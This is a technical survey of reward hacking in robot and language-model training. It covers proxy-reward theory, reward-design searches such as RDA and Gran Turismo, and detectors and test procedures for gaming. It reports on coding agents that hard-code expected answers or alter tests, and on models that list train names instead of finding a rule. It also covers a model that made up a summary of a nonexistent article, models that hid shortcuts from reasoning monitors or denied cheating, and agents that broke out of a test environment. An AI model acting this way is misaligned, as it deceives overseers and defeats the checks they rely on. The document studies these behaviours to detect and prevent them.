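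Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the boat race, $\pi'$ finishes the course and $\pi$ circles in the lagoon. Neither policy has to be optimal, because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through or where it will stop.

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room. Ignoring the kitchen can make two plans tie when one is better, but it never reverses their order.

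This changes if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The second has a higher true reward than the first (1.5 versus 1) but a lower proxy reward (0.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy reward is safe from exploitation only in two trivial cases: when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

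The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these visit counts along which the return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction differs even slightly from the true reward's, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. When action probabilities can vary freely, some policy produces that change.

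It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both restrictions still allow small changes in the action probabilities, so the same argument applies.

If the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies, and at least two of them differ in their visit counts, then every true reward has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies tie and no pair is in the wrong order. Although such a proxy exists, a language model may write a reward that isn't one.

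The definition is very strict because it counts a reversal of any size, even between policies that no agent would learn. It also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change but would earn a low proxy reward for it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be exploited. They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deployment.

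### Why a good correlation can break down

Almost every proxy is hackable, and choosing one that correlates well with the goal may not prevent hacking. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* cites research on correlated proxies finding that a strong correlation under a reference policy can disappear after enough optimisation. The correlation is an average over the behaviour the reference policy produces. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that was too rare to affect the average.

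Suppose that in a boat race, one attempt in a thousand circles in a lagoon, and the rest are split evenly between slow and fast finishes. Slow finishes have a score and a true value of 5, fast finishes have 10 for both, and circling has a score of 12 and a true value of 0. Across all attempts, the correlation between score and true value is 0.99.

Suppose training maximises the score minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from ordinary behaviour. Then the probability of each kind of attempt is proportional to its original probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, by the formula given earlier for the wrong-drawer experiments. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

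| Optimisation | Attempts that circle | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.5% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.4% | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 9.9% | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 86% | 11.7 | 1.4 |

Stronger optimisation at first improves both the score and the true value, but then the true value collapses while the score keeps rising. In the last row, nearly all attempts either finish fast or circle, so the correlation is close to −1.

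Skalse and colleagues cite experiments that show this pattern, some with a sudden collapse. In one set of tests with hand-made proxies, optimisation led to gaming in five of nine settings. They also mention that Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to cartwheel under stronger optimisation and scored so highly that it broke the simulator. A reward that works with one learning algorithm can therefore fail with a better one.

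### The package that the robot threw

An agent can game a success measure in the same way as a reward. Lee and colleagues studied this with their Reward Design Agent (RDA), which checks how a robot completes a task as well as whether it does.

RDA has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks and write several candidate rewards, each with one component per subtask. A separate agent trains on each candidate. GPT-5 then reviews images from three recordings of each agent, along with the reward components at each step, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score in writing. The candidate with the highest average score is selected, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code. A search has five rounds.

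Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, using the same language model and training budget for both. They measured success with each benchmark's own completion test. To measure how well each policy followed the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos per policy, four times each, on a five-point scale, and converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1.

On 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, the methods performed similarly. RDA had 0.90 success and 0.95 agreement, and Eureka had 0.87 for both. RDA was the only method to plug a charger into a socket. The results differed more on four tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot.

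| Task | Eureka, success | RDA, success | Eureka, agreement | RDA, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Deliver a package | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Open a door and go through | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Basketball layup | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The package task, described earlier, is the clearest case of gaming. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead of pushing it, but this method still scored 0.95 on the ordinary success measure.

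RDA's first agents didn't follow the instruction either. In one example, the robot leaned its torso on the box and pushed it forwards. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the rear of the box at 0.5, citing a hand-contact component of only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. Its explanation was that the rewards for forward motion outweighed the reward for using the hands, and it rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms.

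It then changed the code. In simplified form, the new lines are:

```
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward_reward = forward_reward × both_hands
progress_reward = progress_reward × both_hands
```

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, their average is 0.5 but their minimum is 0.1. The robot now gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the box, so it can no longer make up for keeping one hand off the box by pushing harder. GPT-5 also raised the weight on hand contact and lowered the weight on speed. Over the search, agreement on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

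The repaired reward is still a proxy, because its "contact" score measures how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, not whether the hand touches the box. A hand hovering 5 centimetres behind the centre scores about 0.77, while a palm flat on the box 20 centimetres to one side of the centre scores about 0.36. A robot that held both hands near the centre and pushed with its knees could therefore score higher than one that pushed with its palms well apart.

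To see which parts of RDA helped, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time on the charger and package tasks. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the video analysis raised agreement to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised agreement only to 0.84. It seemed to raise success to 1.00, but this gain is doubtful because RDA's average success on the same two tasks is about 0.84 in the main results.

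There are several reasons to treat the agreement scores with caution:

- Each task has only three random seeds, and the comparison covers only four HumanoidBench tasks.
- RDA selects rewards by a model's rating of videos, and the final test is another model's rating of videos. GPT-4.1 is a different model from GPT-5 but comes from the same company, and the two may share blind spots.
- The judge gave RDA full marks for the basketball layup, although the robot never scored. Without this task, RDA's lead in agreement shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.
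- The rating scale is unclear. Dividing a rating from 1 to 5 by 5, as the paper describes, can't give less than 0.2, but some of the published scores are 0.

The paper also gives two sets of numbers for the benchmark's human-written rewards on HumanoidBench. The text has 0.25 for agreement and 0.08 for success, while the chart has 0.16 and 0.05, which match the averages of the individual task results. RDA and Eureka do much better than either version, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between them.

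The video diagnosis depends partly on the reward. GPT-5 is instructed to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. If a reward component measures the wrong thing, it can distort both the diagnosis and the agent's training.

### Illegal shortcuts in Gran Turismo

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward search in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, on a goal with no ready-made measure of success. The instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

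In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and a filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements. A separate agent trained on each of the five. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a person wrote a comment on the winner for use in the next round.

The researchers compared the final agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward experts had refined over a long period. Each agent started last in races against 19 cars. The researchers first measured rule-breaking by time spent in contact with other cars, but they had to add time spent off the course because some agents took illegal shortcuts. An agent counted as valid if it did no worse on either measure than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

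| Version of the search | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, model chooses, person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, model chooses and comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The model agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the judges agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, the model's agreement fell to 63%. Seven of the ten searches without human comments still ended with an invalid agent, one that broke the rules.

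A model may still be able to replace the person. The human comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the racing rules well. The model that wrote the automatic comments was instructed not to judge any behaviour as good or bad, so its comments could describe a shortcut but not identify it as a problem. A prompt that asked for criticism might have worked better.

The evaluation could also miss some rule-breaking. The model judge saw only the first lap or the first three minutes of a race. For the final test, the researchers ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance, which may have left out the worst races.

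The filter uses the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, a measure that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed for checking whether a reward is correct. Given $n$ pairs of recordings with a known preference, of which the reward ranks $P$ correctly, the coefficient is

$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

A reward that agrees with 30 of 40 preferences scores 0.5, and one whose rankings are random scores about 0. The filter needed about 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance which rewards would produce the preferred agents. Each search collected only ten per round, so Ma, Subramanian and colleagues concluded that the filter probably contributed little.

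A further experiment showed that two rewards can correlate almost perfectly and still train agents that behave differently. The researchers took the final rewards from two weak searches and tuned the weights until each reward correlated almost perfectly with the best reward they had found, as measured on laps from different stages of one agent's training. They then trained new agents on the tuned rewards. One reward improved performance. With the other, agents finished in better places but collided more than agents trained on the best reward.

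### Perturbing the evaluator

Whether the evaluator is a success measure, a vision-language model or a panel of people, it can make mistakes that an agent learns to exploit. An *evaluator stress test* looks for these mistakes by changing the evaluator's input and checking whether the rating changes when it should and stays the same when it shouldn't.

The earlier checks on visual rewards used recordings from before training. A stress test is more useful on the trained agent's highest-rated attempts, because any exploit will be there. For the basketball task, a tester could show the judge the same attempt from another camera, which shouldn't change the rating. The tester could then cut the video just before the robot releases the ball. If the judge still gives the highest rating, it isn't checking whether the ball goes in. For the package task, the tester could pair a video of pushing with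 an instruction to throw. If the judge gives the same rating as it does with an instruction to push, it is only checking where the package ends up.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six detectors that monitor training. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value. Another raises an alarm if the correlation between the two rewards falls more than 0.5 below its expected level. Others check for unusual sequences of actions, implausibly high scores, or interference with the code that calculates the reward.

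Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 environments. They judged 78.4% of the episodes that the detectors flagged to be gaming, and the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes they labelled as gaming. The first two detectors need the true reward, so these results are useful mainly where someone already has a second measure of the goal. Like the reward-flooding detector described earlier, detectors that look only for unusual behaviour may raise false alarms, for example by flagging an agent that has found a better legitimate strategy.

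In January 2026, the same researchers revised the paper as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, adding a stress test that perturbs the evaluator. The two percentages for reinforcement learning are the same in both versions. Since the first version had no such test, these percentages are not evidence that perturbing the evaluator improves detection.

### A test procedure

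*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes five levels of assurance for a generated reward: it has the right format, it runs, its terms mean what they should, training on it produces the intended behaviour, and it has a structural guarantee. Tests for whether the agent exploits the reward concern the fourth level, so they require a trained agent.

**Researchers can test for exploitation by comparing the reward with a second measure of the goal during training.** Before training starts, they choose a measure that shares as little as possible with the reward. If the reward is code, this could be people's ratings of videos of the agent. If a vision-language model gives the reward, it could be a sensor reading or a simulator variable. They save the policy at regular intervals and evaluate each saved version on both measures.

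| Reward | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Training is working so far |
| Rises | Falls | The agent is exploiting the reward |
| Rises | Stays flat | The agent is collecting intermediate rewards, which may be gaming or an early stage of learning |
| Falls | Rises | The reward leaves out or penalises something useful |
| Falls | Falls | Training has become unstable |

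Results from a small number of test episodes can be misleading. If success falls from 80% to 60%, with each rate measured over 50 episodes, the drop is only a little over twice its standard error, so running more episodes is worthwhile before changing the reward.

A random sample of recordings shows what the agent usually does but may miss a rare exploit, so reviewers should also watch the attempts with the highest rewards and those where the reward and the independent measure disagree most. They should have the full instruction at hand, including how the agent is supposed to do the task. In the package task, someone who checked only the final position would have approved the throw.

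Testers can look for high-reward failures by sorting the failed episodes recorded during training by reward, which takes little work. They can also write simple policies that cheat, such as standing still, circling, or holding both hands near the box without touching it, and calculate their returns. A more thorough method, which follows from the definition of a hackable proxy, is to train an agent to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of the independent measure. If this agent finds a policy that scores higher on the proxy than an agent that does the task as intended, but much lower on the independent measure, the reward needs fixing.

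This search can find only exploits that the independent measure scores as failures. It would have missed the thrown package if that measure had been the benchmark's test of success.

**The revision should target the part of the reward that caused the failure.** If the agent loops to collect an intermediate bonus, replacing the bonus with potential-based shaping may be enough. If it finishes the task in a forbidden way, the reward for completion has to change, because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies of the original reward unchanged. At least one training run with the revised reward should start from scratch, since a policy that continues from the old one may keep its old behavior or miss an exploit that a new agent would find.

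**A retest should use held-out cases**, including new seeds, starting positions, objects and camera angles that played no part in the revision. It should also use a new evaluator, because a judge's approval is no longer independent evidence once the designer has used that judge's comments to improve the reward. For RDA, ratings from people who didn't know which method had produced each video would have been a stronger final test than ratings from GPT-4.1.

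### Does automation add or remove gaming?

People often write rewards that can be gamed, and automation can catch some of their mistakes. In the study by Booth and colleagues described earlier, 53% of the rewards that trained users chose favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout. A program can inspect far more behaviour than most people would. With eight candidates, five rounds and three recordings per candidate, RDA examines 120 recordings in one search for a humanoid task. Although the success rate was already high, it detected that the robot was pushing with its torso. Lee and colleagues mention a follow-up to Eureka in which asking the language model to consider safety made the rewards harder to exploit.

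An automatic search tries many candidate rewards, which makes it more likely to select one whose agent games the success measure. Suppose one candidate in 50 produces such an agent, and that agent gets the highest score. Someone who tries four rewards has an 8% chance of including such a candidate. A search with 80 candidates has an 80% chance, and it will choose that candidate because of its score. A better search algorithm makes this worse unless the measure also improves. Language models can also easily add many terms to a reward, and *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* notes that each additional proxy objective gives the reward another way to diverge from the task.

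On HumanoidBench, Eureka did better on success and RDA did better on a model's rating of the videos, in each case the kind of measure the method's search selected for. Automation therefore seems to reduce the kinds of gaming its evaluator can detect and increase the risk of the kinds it can't. No study has yet measured the overall effect by giving people and programs the same tasks and number of training runs and having an independent panel judge the results.

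The Gran Turismo results suggest that a little human feedback can improve a search. A person watched one agent per round and wrote at most four comments during each search. All ten searches with these comments produced valid agents, compared with three of the ten without them.

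## Rewards written automatically for training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, solve mathematical problems and answer questions. The agent is the language model, and the goal is a request in words. The state is the text so far and any files the model can open and change. An action is the next piece of text or a command to the computer. The reward usually comes once, when the model submits its work.

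For a coding task, the reward can come from tests, which run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For a question with a definite answer, an answer checker compares the model's answer with the correct one. Training with rewards from tests and answer checkers is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). For an open-ended request, such as one for medical advice, developers can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and have another language model decide which criteria the response meets.

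Language models can write all of these checks, and the large number of tasks is a strong reason to use them for this. A robot needs one good reward function, and a search such as Eureka's can train 80 agents to find it. A language model may train on thousands of tasks, each with its own check. Training a separate model to test each check would take far too much compute, so developers have to find most mistakes by inspecting the checks or the finished model's behaviour.

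### Tests for code

Suppose the request is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. A language model might write these tests:

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 7 |
| 5, 5, 3 | 3 |

The first two lists are in ascending order, so a program that returns the second-to-last number passes both tests, and a reward based on them alone would be too weak. The third test catches that program, but the request doesn't make clear whether the second-largest number in 5, 5, 3 is 5 or 3, so a programmer who reasonably chose 5 would fail.

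A developer can look for both faults automatically. A correct program should pass every test, and each deliberately broken program should fail at least one. But if the same model writes the tests and the correct program, it will probably interpret the request the same way in both, and the check will find nothing wrong. Programs from several models would be more likely to give different outputs for 5, 5, 3 and so expose the ambiguity.

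Small error rates in individual tests add up over a task. If a task has 20 independent tests, each with a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 67%. The other third of tasks have at least one faulty test. An honest solution to one of these tasks can't earn the full reward, but a program that treats the faulty test as a special case can, so training on the task rewards only gaming.

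In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how coding agents behave on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. They gave each agent a folder with the problem, a solution template, a testing script and all but 30% of the tests, holding back at most ten per problem. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. GPT-5 found seven of these, and the researchers found the other two by hand.

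| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests: wrote in the expected answers or altered the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Sound tests: submitted a partial solution that suits the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Faulty tests: wrote in the expected answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The last row covers only nine problems, so each one counts for 11 percentage points. Even so, all three agents gamed the faulty tests far more often than the sound ones. None of them was being trained during the experiment, so it shows habits they already had. Training with a reward based on faulty tests would strengthen those habits.

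The partial solutions are harder to classify. Some solve small inputs properly and return a fixed answer for large ones. Claude Code submitted about 30 partial solutions to problems with sound tests, and about 24 of them failed at least one test that Claude Code could see. Those 24 would earn nothing from a reward that requires every test to pass, but many would earn partial credit from a reward equal to the share of tests passed, which is denser and easier to learn from.

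Hidden tests were of limited help. Six of Claude Code's solutions to problems with sound tests passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Two of these were honest attempts with a mistake. Three partial solutions passed all the tests, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Gabor and colleagues suggest having an advanced model write more thorough tests before the evaluation. They didn't try this, and the new tests would need the same checks for errors as the old ones.

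### A checker that accepted a list instead of a rule

A program can also generate a whole environment, including the tasks and the checker. SLR-Bench does this for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker has to run the submitted rule on the trains rather than compare it with a stored answer, because many differently worded rules can be correct.

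*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed that a checker of this kind was too weak when it tested only whether the submission labelled each train in the puzzle correctly. Although the request explicitly asked for the underlying pattern, some models submitted a list of the eastbound trains by name. Such a list gets every label right but can't classify a new train.

GPT-5 also submitted lists written as a rule, with a condition that looked general but named individual cars. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training encourages models to hide their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the model was required to give a rule and put its list in that format. The outputs alone don't show which explanation is right.

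To detect the shortcut, they gave every train and car a new name and left colours and other attributes unchanged. Let $T$ be the original puzzle, $T^\Phi$ the renamed one and $H$ the model's submission. Then

$$H \text{ is a shortcut if it is correct on } T \text{ but incorrect on } T^\Phi$$

The rule about red cars works equally well after the renaming. A list that includes "train 0" fails, because no train has that name any more. The model submits only one answer, before the renaming, so the test needs no access to the model's internal workings.

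GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, took such shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, all trained without it, never did. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 were on the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These groups of models differ in more than their training method, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same base model with Olmo 3's method, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. For the model trained with the weak checker, scores under the two checkers began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero for the model trained with the stricter checker.

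This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcut, at least for this kind of puzzle. The stricter checker still doesn't guarantee a general rule. A model could list each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths instead of its name. That list would still pass, since renaming the trains doesn't change these attributes, but it would be no better than a list of names at classifying new trains. Testing the submission on new trains, labelled by the rule that generated the puzzle, would catch most such lists.

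Checkers that look only at a final answer have a similar weakness, because a correct answer can follow from an invalid argument. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measures how often this happens on hard science problems. Invalid shortcuts produced 44.1% of the answers for which GPT-4.1 received credit, the highest share of any model, and 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the lowest. The true shares are probably higher, because the detector missed some shortcuts. Shortcuts were rare on easy problems. These numbers come from an evaluation, but a reward based on the same checker would give invalid arguments as much credit as valid ones.

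### Rubrics

When a task has no single right answer, a language model can write a rubric from the request. For "Explain to this patient how to take the medicine", it might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the dose and how often to take it | 5 |
| Names the side effects that require a doctor | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |

A second model reads the response and sets $c_i$ to 1 for each criterion $i$ that it meets and to 0 for the others. With $w_i$ as the points, the reward is

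$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A response that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. Like a robot's reward, the score is a weighted sum of terms, and a designer can read and change each criterion separately. The criteria can also fail in the same way. A response that gives the wrong dose still meets the criterion "states the dose". Changing the criterion to "states the correct dose" helps only if the rubric includes that dose or the judge knows it. Because this rubric doesn't deduct points for length, a model can also add a sentence for every criterion it might have missed.

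*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested what models do when a criterion covers only the form of the work. In one of its eight settings, the model had to complete a set of small tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The grader checked only whether every task had an answer in the right format, and the model had access to this information. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

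Another setting used customers' ratings in place of a grader. The model acted as a customer service agent and was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared how often it omitted the link for angry and for friendly customers. If it omits the link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones, the gaming rate is 20%. Subtracting the rate for friendly customers removes cases where the model merely forgot.

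Gabor and colleagues ran a small comparison between human reviewers and language models applying written criteria. Each model read the problem and the submitted program, then classified the program as gaming, a partial solution or a legitimate attempt. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human reviewers every time. GPT-5 caught every known case of gaming but wrongly flagged one legitimate program. The models made more errors on problems with faulty tests, where people could also reasonably disagree.

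The sample is too small to rank the good judges, because Codex and Claude Code hard-coded the expected answers only four times between them on the sound problems. People only spot-checked the programs that no automatic method had flagged, so they could have missed other cases. The judges also assessed finished work from agents that had never trained against them. If a judge's verdict becomes the reward, training will favour whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

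### How often models game their checks

Gaming rates in late 2026 differed widely between models. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. It counts as gaming any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one example, an agent freed space in a shared store by deleting a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a gaming rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

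The low rates may depend on the difficulty of the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), published a month earlier, gave coding models hard problems they had not seen, in an environment secured against known shortcuts. Nearly every model tried to find a copy of the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The study included no GPT models. Gabor and colleagues found that gaming had declined in successive Anthropic reasoning models, but caution that it may now occur on harder tasks than those in their fixed set.

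How models rank on gaming also changes from one evaluation to another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed sound tests far more than the other models in *EvilGenie*, but it was one of the two models that gamed least in the eight settings used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. A low rate of gaming on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will rarely game a different kind of check.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four models with versions that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks (in one case, with an additional training method). The further-trained version gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the complicated settings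 to game them.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable checks, and their models learned to exploit the checks very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the results of an exploitable checker and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

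The results are compatible if the outcome depends on how often a model already takes the shortcut when training begins. In the formula from the wrong-drawer experiments, training multiplies the probability of each attempt by an amount that depends only on its reward. If a shortcut and a real solution both earn a reward of 1, the ratio of their probabilities on that task stays the same.

| Task | Real solutions at the start | Shortcuts at the start | Share of reward that goes to shortcuts |
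|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 1% | 67% |
| Hard, shortcut difficult to find | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Listing trains is easy to think of, so a model will probably do it now and then without any training. Exploiting a coding environment may require several unusual steps in a row, which an untrained model hardly ever takes. The table also suggests why gaming is concentrated on hard problems, and why adding very hard tasks to a training set can be risky if their checks are weak. A habit learned on one task can also carry over to others, which makes matters worse, but the table leaves this effect out.

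### Scoring the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention a shortcut openly there. Developers could try to discourage gaming by penalising such passages. To estimate how training on the reasoning affects it, Google analysed a small training run in which the scoring process could see the reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used words related to gaming 61% less often, but features of its solutions that tend to accompany gaming became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

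If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in gaming, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while gaming increased.

This can happen, for example, when passing the tests earns a reward of 1, mentioning a shortcut subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and the model can't solve the task without a shortcut.

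| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't mention it | 1 |

The penalty discourages the model from writing about the shortcut, but not from taking it. The Minecraft agent that looked away from lava found a similar solution.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably what made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although the evidence comes from a single small run that was not part of any released model. Developers can instead leave the reasoning out of the scoring, read it to find faulty checks, and repair those checks.

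Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated can't replace reading its reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### What carries over from robotics

Many of the checks for robot rewards have direct counterparts for language models. Renaming the trains corresponds to changing one thing in a simulator and comparing the rewards. A separate set of tests can serve as the independent measure during training if it doesn't share the gaps of the first set. Reading the highest-scoring attempts is also useful here, and it is easier when an attempt is a page of text or code.

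Unlike a robot arm, a language model may be able to edit the program that computes its reward. A coding agent, for example, often works on the computer that holds its tests. Developers can prevent tampering by computing the final score on a separate machine with the original tests, but this doesn't fix a weak test. Containment can also fail. InternetUA describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

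Unlike a robot trained from scratch, a language model can also follow instructions about gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them give up on a task they couldn't complete, greatly reduced gaming without eliminating it. The option to give up is especially useful where a check may be faulty, because it lets an honest model report the problem. During training, however, the model will learn to use this option only if it earns more than a failed attempt and less than a real solution. Even then, an undetected shortcut earns more than giving up, because it receives the full reward.

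The judge and the agent may also make the same mistakes, because two language models have usually learned from much of the same text, and sometimes the same company has trained both. If both have learned the same wrong dose for a drug, the agent gives that dose in its first answer and the judge accepts it. A vision model that scores a robot can also make systematic mistakes, but the robot has no tendency to share them and has to discover them by trial and error.

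Suppose the agent gets 20% of its answers wrong. If the judge overlooks one wrong answer in ten, 2% of all answers are wrong but rewarded. If the agent and the judge share many misconceptions, the judge might overlook six in ten, and 12% of all answers would be wrong but rewarded. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote would not help much, because the judge would repeat the misconception each time.

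*EvilGenie* can't show whether GPT-5 is too lenient with its own work, because on problems with sound tests, people classified only two solutions from Codex, which runs on GPT-5, as gaming or partial. A better test would have several models judge one another's mistakes, with experts deciding what is right, and compare how often each model accepts errors from its own family with how often it accepts errors from others. Until someone has done this for a given judge, checks that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as running the program or looking up the dose in a reference source, are the safer choice for part of the reward.

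## When a reward can carry over to a new environment

The tests so far check a reward in the environment it was designed for. People often want to reuse it elsewhere, for example on a heavier robot arm, on a wet floor, or in a real kitchen after training in a simulated one. The policy usually has to change because different movements now work, but the goal is the same, so the old reward might still be right. That depends on details of the reward that make no difference in the first environment.

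### A definition of transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure transfer by what the person loses. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward that an algorithm has recovered from demonstrations. For any dynamics $P$, let $\pi_P(r)$ be the optimal policy under the true reward and $\pi_P(\hat r)$ the optimal policy under the recovered one. $J_P$ is a policy's expected return under the *true* reward. The recovered reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of dynamics $\mathcal{P}$ if

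$$J_P\big(\pi_P(r)\big) - J_P\big(\pi_P(\hat r)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in } \mathcal{P}$$

A new agent trains on the recovered reward in the new environment until its policy is optimal for that reward, and the policy is then evaluated under the true reward. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, transfer is exact.

Whether a reward is transferable therefore depends on the set of environments considered, which must all share the same states, actions and true reward. The definition also assumes that training finds the optimal policy. A reward can meet the definition and still be too hard to learn from, like the sparse reward on the larger key-and-door grid.

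### When two actions swap effects

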